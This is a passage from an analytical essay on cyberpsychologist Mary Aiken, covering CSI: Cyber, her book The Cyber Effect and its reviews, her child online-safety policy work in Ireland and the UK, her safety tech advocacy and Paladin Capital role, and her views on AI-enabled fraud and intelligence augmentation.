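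Leviathan Security's *Unpopular Opinion* made a better argument for the show. The security firm conceded the show's errors but noted that experts had also mocked the earlier *CSI* series, which people later credited with drawing recruits into forensic science. Leviathan hoped *CSI: Cyber* would do the same for cybersecurity, which was short of staff.

The numbers behind that precedent are hard to believe. Zuiker said that applications to be a crime scene investigator in Las Vegas had risen from 10 a year to 55,000, which would be roughly one for every 40 people living in the area. Even if the figure were correct, it would apply to the original *CSI*, which ran for 15 years, and not to a spin-off that lasted two seasons.

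Neither Aiken and Zuiker nor their critics cited any research on how *CSI: Cyber* affected its viewers. In principle, researchers could have tested this without much difficulty by asking people before and after an episode how likely they thought various crimes were, and checking later whether they had changed a password. Without such a study, Grigsby's claim that the show would distort the public's view of crime and Aiken's claim that it would leave the public better informed are both predictions. Both could be right, since a viewer might become more careful with a baby monitor and also more frightened of kidnappers.

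The show made Aiken famous, but the fame did not always help her reputation among specialists. McKeay (2015), a security writer, said few people in his field would be happy to be known as the inspiration for *CSI: Cyber*, but he thought society needed the type of work she was doing.

### The argument of The Cyber Effect

Aiken was writing a book for general readers while the series was in production. *The Cyber Effect* came out in Britain three months after the cancellation, on 18 August 2016 according to Hachette UK's *The Cyber Effect* (2016). Only Aiken's name is on the cover, but the American writer Martha Sherrill also worked on the book. On her website's page *The Cyber Effect*, Sherrill says she is "very proud to have collaborated" with Aiken. A Romanian edition followed in 2019.

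The book's central claim is that people behave differently online, and that the internet amplifies and escalates tendencies they already have. Aiken treats cyberspace as an environment people enter rather than just a tool they use. The mechanisms she describes include the online disinhibition effect and online syndication, which she also used to explain youth hacking and here applies to people with extreme sexual interests or views.

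This is plausible, but amplification is hard to demonstrate because the internet also makes behaviour more visible. A fetish that seems to have spread may only have become easier to find. Aiken's later work gives a reason for caution about disinhibition in particular, since *Intention to Hack?* found that toxic disinhibition did not directly predict hacking.

### Babies and screens

The most disputed part of the book concerns small children. Aiken makes two arguments, which a short review on her website summarises. The first is that babies learn non-verbal communication from faces, so a parent absorbed in a phone gives them less of the "face time" they need. The second is about children's own use of devices. Here she relies partly on the Association of Teachers and Lecturers, a UK trade union, which had linked toddlers' use of tablets to delays in speaking.

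The union's warning is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence that tablets cause poor speech. Teachers see children who arrive at school speaking poorly, and they may hear that these children use tablets a lot, but they do not see how the same children would have developed without tablets. A tired parent with little help may talk less to a child and hand over a tablet more often. Parents may also give screens to children who are already hard to talk with.

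Better evidence would come from following children from infancy and measuring their speech before and after they start using tablets. An experiment that helped randomly chosen families cut down on screen use would be better still. It would also have to test Aiken's arguments about toddlers' tablets and parents' phones separately, because taking away a toddler's tablet does not reduce a parent's phone use.

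Aiken replies that society cannot wait. As the Washington Free Beacon's *Nuke the Internet From Orbit?* explains her position, nobody will know how hours of screen use from birth affect the brain until today's children have grown up, and by then it will be too late to help them. This is a good argument for easy precautions, such as putting the phone away while feeding a baby, but a weaker one for telling parents that screens have already harmed their children, because the research hasn't been done and might not find harm.

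### Games and compulsion

Aiken gives a clearer mechanism for compulsive behaviour. Many online games contain "compulsion loops", in which a player completes a task, receives a reward and immediately has a reason to start the next task. She argues that companies build these loops deliberately and should be accountable for them.

This argument is hard to reconcile with another theme of the book, that technology is "neutral", neither good nor bad in itself. A game designed to be hard to put down is not neutral in any useful sense. In a 2015 magazine article, Aiken herself described technology as designed to be rewarding, engaging and seductive, and her case for holding companies responsible is stronger if she keeps to that view.

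Her evidence on how much harm results is more dramatic than representative. The book describes gamers who played until they died. Such cases show that extreme compulsion exists, but not how common it is among the hundreds of millions of people who play. According to the Washington Free Beacon, she also repeats two figures from Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist. He puts the average boy's gaming at 10,000 hours by the age of 21, and his viewing of pornography at 50 videos a week.

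Ten thousand hours between the ages of 7 and 21 is just under two hours a day, which is a lot but believable. Fifty videos a week is harder to believe, because it means the average boy watches about seven a day. If half of boys watched none, the other half would have to average 14. The figure could be true only if "video" included very short clips or if a few heavy users pulled up the average, and in either case it would not describe a typical boy.

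### Reviews

*The Cyber Effect* received plenty of praise in the press. Extracts on Mary Aiken's website include a "Best Science Pick" from Nature, advice from The Times that parents stop what they are doing and get a copy, and the Sunday Times's description of the book as "a social alarm bell". Her side chose these extracts, so they leave out any reservations. The Publishers Weekly review was also largely favourable, and found her stories of gaming, online dating and murders for internet fame strong enough to stand alone.

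Other reviewers liked the message more than the book. The popsciencebooks blog found "huge flaws" in *The Cyber Effect* (2016) but gave it five stars because the subject was so important. The Washington Free Beacon complained of trite phrases, pointless rhetorical questions and explanations of the obvious, including a definition of "logic". It still called the book "an invaluable service" and thought it was at its best when Aiken simply presented data and anecdotes.

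The most damaging review of *The Cyber Effect* came from Gráinne Kirwan, who had written with Aiken on cyberchondria and helped run IADT's master's in cyberpsychology. In *A battle cry echoing from media portals* (The Psychologist, 2017), she found the book very readable but said it made little use of more than two decades of cyberpsychology research and only occasional use of relevant work in developmental, cognitive, social and health psychology. Kirwan wrote that Aiken repeatedly regretted the lack of studies and then offered suggestions based on personal observation and cases from the media.

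Kirwan also found the book unbalanced. Aiken had defended her focus on harm by arguing that marketing already advertises the benefits of technology. Kirwan answered that popular psychology books already tend to be negative, and that parents would have gained more from hearing about research findings on the benefits to children. She accepted that the book might make some people more careful with their data or more alert to dangers to their children. But she suspected that most of its readers were already anxious, and that it would reinforce their worries without giving them the other side.

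## Advice on online safety and views on AI

Aiken was advising the Irish government on children and the internet before *The Cyber Effect* came out. In December 2013 the communications minister, Pat Rabbitte, appointed her to an expert group on online bullying and content unsuitable for children, according to RCSI's announcement. The group's seven members included a barrister, a telecoms executive, the head of a parents' council and the president of the school students' union.

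### The Irish advisory group

The Internet Content Governance Advisory Group (2014) made 30 recommendations, many about which public body should do what. The existing Office for Internet Safety would deal only with illegal content. A new National Council for Child Internet Safety, chaired by a minister, would bring together companies, government departments and child protection groups. A national centre would run a helpline and a single website for parents, teachers and children. The group also wanted schools to teach internet safety as a core subject, and the government to extend a 2007 law on menacing and grossly offensive messages to cover electronic communications.

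Rabbitte had asked the group to bear in mind proposals in other countries for internet providers to block pornography and other legal material by default. The group recommended only that the state encourage providers to offer parental controls, and warned that these were not a complete solution.

Progress was slow. Rabbitte set up a team from five departments to carry out the recommendations, according to RCSI's *Expert group on internet content governance publishes report*. But in November 2015 his department was still promising proposals, according to records of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (2015). In 2018 Aiken asked the government to look at the report again, particularly the idea of a single website.

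### The digital age of consent

She made that request on 13 February 2018, when she and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, appeared before an Irish parliamentary committee on children. The Oireachtas's *Cybersecurity for Children and Young Adults* (2018) records their evidence, which was mainly about the digital age of consent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that relies on consent to process a child's personal data needs a parent's permission if the child is under 16. Each country can lower this age to as little as 13. The Irish government planned to lower it to 13, but Aiken and O'Sullivan wanted it set at 16.

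O'Sullivan stressed that the rule concerns data, not access. A child of any age can read Wikipedia, but joining a social network means letting a company collect and use personal information. The government had defended the age of 13 partly by citing a child's right to participate online under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. O'Sullivan pointed out that the convention dates from 1989 and contains no such right.

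Aiken presented the evidence of harm, including lost sleep, anxiety, eating disorders, bullying and sexual blackmail. Almost all of it concerns what children see and do online. If, as O'Sullivan argued, the age of consent has nothing to do with access, raising it would not directly prevent these harms. Some of the evidence was also weak. She said that anxiety and depression among young people had risen by 70% in 25 years, but that period began more than a decade before Facebook existed. She accepted that no long-term studies showed causation, but added that it "does not take a rocket scientist" to see that hardcore pornography would damage an eight-year-old boy.

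Aiken's better argument was that if a 14-year-old has to ask before joining Instagram, a parent learns what the child is using and can judge whether the child is ready. She admitted that there was no rigorous basis for any particular age but called 16 the prudent choice.

This only works if children can't lie about their age, and her own evidence suggested that many under-13s already had social media profiles despite the platforms' rules. She and O'Sullivan therefore asked for much stronger age verification. O'Sullivan suggested that shops could check the age of a phone's user at the time of sale, that software could estimate age from how someone uses a device, or that a public body could issue digital certificates. The pair also wanted:

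- a digital safety commissioner with legal powers
- action against companies that let under-age children use their services
- limits on online advertising to children, or an end to it

Aiken also proposed that experts work out "stages of cybercognitive development". Parents know roughly when a child should stand or talk, but have no equivalent guide to when a child is ready for a smartphone. She preferred advice of this kind to a ban.

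Long, Power and Ward, the heads of three Irish children's and youth organisations, opposed the change in *Child protection is best served by setting the age of digital consent*. They argued that platforms could use a limit of 16 as an excuse not to make their services suitable for younger teenagers. They also argued that children who lied about their age would lose the filters meant to protect them, and that a man accused of grooming could claim he had thought the child was older. A 15-year-old unsure of their sexuality, they said, would need a parent's permission to sign up for a support group's newsletter.

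The newsletter example is the hardest for Aiken to answer, because the parental oversight she wanted could harm that teenager. The law as passed exempts "preventative or counselling services", but Long and colleagues had already complained that nobody had defined the term. The point about lying is weaker, since children also lie to get past a limit of 13, though a higher limit gives more of them a reason to lie.

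The committee's March report supported a digital safety commissioner (Oireachtas, 2018) and, according to The Journal, quoted O'Sullivan in calling for robust age verification. On 16 May the government lost the vote on the age of digital consent in the Dáil, the lower house. RTÉ gave the result as 56 to 51. *Government loses vote as Dáil backs 16 as age of digital consent*, in The Irish Times, gave it as 55 to 51 and reported that 15 members of the main governing party were absent. The justice minister called the outcome disappointing and noted that most respondents to the government's consultation, including the Ombudsman for Children's Office, had recommended 13 (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2018). The *Data Protection Act 2018* (Law Reform Commission, 2018) set the age at 16 and required a review to begin within three years.

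Aiken and O'Sullivan may well have helped to bring this about, though there is no record of how many votes they changed. The politicians who questioned them in February included members of Fianna Fáil and Labour, the two parties behind the winning amendment, and one questioner called their evidence "mind-blowing".

### The UK report on safety tech

Age verification is an example of safety tech, meaning products that protect people from harmful content, contact or conduct online. The UK government gave the term official backing in *Safer technology, safer users* (2020), the first attempt to define and measure the industry. Sam Donaldson of the consultancy Perspective Economics led the research, with Davidson and Aiken as advisers, according to the University of East London's *UEL academics reveal UK as world leader in safety tech*.

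The report sorted products by where they operate:

| Level | What the products do |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Find and remove known illegal images, usually by comparing files with a list of digital fingerprints |
| Platform | Flag grooming, bullying or hate speech to human moderators; check users' ages |
| Device or network | Filter what a child's phone or a school's network can reach |
| Information environment | Check facts and flag disinformation |

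Donaldson's team counted 70 specialist firms in the UK, with about 1,700 staff and £226 million in revenue in 2019. Revenue had grown by about 35% a year since 2016, and the team thought it could pass £1 billion by the mid-2020s. These were estimates for a very young industry in which 59% of the firms had fewer than ten employees. The figures exclude the tools that large companies such as Microsoft and Facebook build for themselves.

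These figures don't show whether the products make anyone safer. The report recommended research into "what works", but most of its advice to government was about helping the industry grow through exports, public contracts and a trade association.

### The Ofcom study

Aiken and her UEL colleagues addressed harm more directly in a 2021 study for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which was preparing guidance for video-sharing platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. Ofcom wanted to know which risks to children were most common and how they arose. The team reviewed 186 papers and planned to use them to classify harms by relative size.

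The team decided that this was "neither feasible, useful, practicable or proportionate". Researchers disagreed about what counted as a risk or a harm. Most studies had questioned people only once, so they could not separate cause from effect. Children's reactions also varied with their age, mental health and friendships, so the same video might upset one child and not another. The team instead listed nine broad kinds of risk, along with the benefits of being online and possible solutions.

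The evidence supported this conclusion, which was far more careful than Aiken's testimony in Dublin three years earlier. The study also adequately covered benefits, including a sense of belonging for isolated or LGBTQ+ teenagers, which supports the Irish charities' point about the newsletter. However, its unranked list gave Ofcom little help in setting priorities, such as whether a regulator with limited staff should deal first with grooming or poor sleep.

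The researchers also added two questions outside Ofcom's area of interest, one of them about which safety tech could reduce harm. They suggested that platforms unable to meet the new rules on their own could buy services from specialist firms.

### The case for safety tech

Aiken argues that cybersecurity protects data, networks and devices but not the people who use them. As she told Rhodes, "your data is never going to suffer from low self-esteem". A bullying message can reach its target over a secure network. She concludes that people need protection too, and that psychologists should help to design it.

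The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular product is worth buying. Matching files against a list of known abuse images is a well-defined task, and software does it reliably. Spotting bullying is much harder, because friends insult each other affectionately and a cruel message can look harmless to an outsider. A tool that gets this wrong will miss victims and report innocent children, and it may have to read private messages to work. Each safety tech product therefore needs to be judged on evidence about errors and privacy as well as sales.

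### Paladin Capital

Aiken is also Chief Scientist Safety Tech at Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and safety tech companies. The firm's website does not give the date of her appointment, but she spoke at a conference of its advisory group in March 2016. In May 2020, the month the UK report came out, the firm's *Safety Tech* described her as an expert adviser on that report and a strategic adviser helping the firm find opportunities in the sector. The UK report lists her under the University of East London.

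Aiken and Donaldson then wrote *Towards a Safer Nation* (2022), a Paladin Capital Group study of the American market that used nearly the same definition of safety tech. Her website also lists her as a co-author of Paladin's 2023 and 2024 international reports on the industry.

Aiken cites these Paladin reports again in *The cyberpsychology of AI-enabled cybercrime*, a May 2026 article for UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. She uses them to show the size of the safety tech industry, including $2.7 billion of investment in 195 deals since 2023. One of the article's six recommendations is to "Invest in Safety Tech as a complement to cybersecurity", provided that the products respect privacy and human rights.

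The article names Paladin as the source of the reports, but the author's note at the end does not mention Aiken's post at the firm, which could benefit if the recommendation were followed. The note lists her two professorships, her work with INTERPOL and Europol, and three professional memberships. It is unclear who wrote the note or whether UNICRI asked contributors to declare commercial roles.

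### AI and deception

Most of the article is about crime, and its main claim about AI is that the technology "changes the economics of deception". Fraudsters have long exploited people's tendency to obey authority, rush when something seems urgent, and continue once they have taken a small first step. Tailoring a lie to one victim used to take time, but a language model can translate, personalise and rewrite it for almost nothing.

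Her main example is a fraud against the engineering firm Arup, carried out without breaking into its systems. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office authorised transfers of almost HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of several senior colleagues.

Aiken attributes the employee's compliance to conformity, the need to go along with a group. A simpler explanation is that the employee believed the bosses were real and did what they asked, as people at work normally do. Either way, her remedy is a good one: companies should confirm large payments through a separate channel and approve them in stages. If the employee has to ring the finance director on a known number, a convincing video is not enough to get a payment approved.

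Aiken recommends building pauses and independent checks into risky steps, such as making a payment or giving someone wider access to a system. Both have to be rare enough that staff still pay attention to them. She told TechSpective in October 2025 that attackers can get past multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, because people are overloaded with requests.

In the same interview she advised people to "think like a profiler" and study a suspicious message for capital letters, urgency and timing. This advice is more useful than "don't click the link", which she says nobody hears any more, but AI makes it less reliable because a model can write a calm, well-spelled message in the boss's usual style. Checking independently that a message is genuine works even when nobody notices anything odd.

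The Arup fraud used deepfakes, but criminals were impersonating bosses to obtain payments long before that technology existed. Confirming a payment through a separate channel was already standard advice.

Aiken summed up her view to TechSpective as "AI doesn't just hack machines—it hacks minds." The journalist added that this may be "the defining threat of our time". Connect Speakers Bureau, a speakers' agency, wrongly credits the journalist's remark to Aiken as well.

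### Intelligence augmentation

Aiken is more hopeful about AI as a tool. She prefers intelligence augmentation, in which computers extend human thinking instead of replacing it. She told TechSpective that the future lay in "smart agents" that understand behaviour and work alongside people. Such an agent might warn an accountant that a payment request shows the usual signs of manipulation. To do this well, it would need a lot of information about how the accountant works and makes mistakes, which would also be valuable to an attacker or an intrusive employer.

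She gave her reasons in *Human-Centred Security*, an undated interview in European Business Magazine. It must be from late 2023 or later, because she refers to Britain's Online Safety Act as existing law. She thinks much of the alarm about AI is moral panic. She said scientists "barely understand how the human brain works", so the idea of building something to replicate or replace it is "a flawed premise".

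This argument conflates copying the brain with performing its tasks. A chess program beats grandmasters without thinking as they do, and its programmers did not need a theory of the brain to write it.

Whether AI makes people redundant will depend on how well and cheaply it does their work, and it doesn't have to resemble a brain to do that. In the same interview, Aiken weakens her own argument by saying that quantum computing combined with AI may come close to mimicking human intelligence.

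Her choice of authority is also awkward. She takes the idea of augmentation from J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer pioneer whose 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" described a partnership between people and machines. Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. In a passage quoted in Campbell's *J. C. R. Icarus*, he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", after a fairly long interim. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads the paper as treating augmentation as a stage that may pass.

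Augmentation can still be a good goal even if machines can replace people, but Aiken then needs a different argument for it. She would have to explain why people should stay in charge of work that machines could do alone, and what would persuade employers to keep paying them.

Aiken does not seem to have commented publicly on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or on the risk of losing control of them. In November 2016 she took part in a Dublin event subtitled "Will AI Mean The End of Work, or The End of Humans?", but her contribution is listed as "The Future of Cyber Crime". In the UNICRI article, she describes the danger as coming from criminals who use AI and does not discuss systems that act against their operators' wishes.
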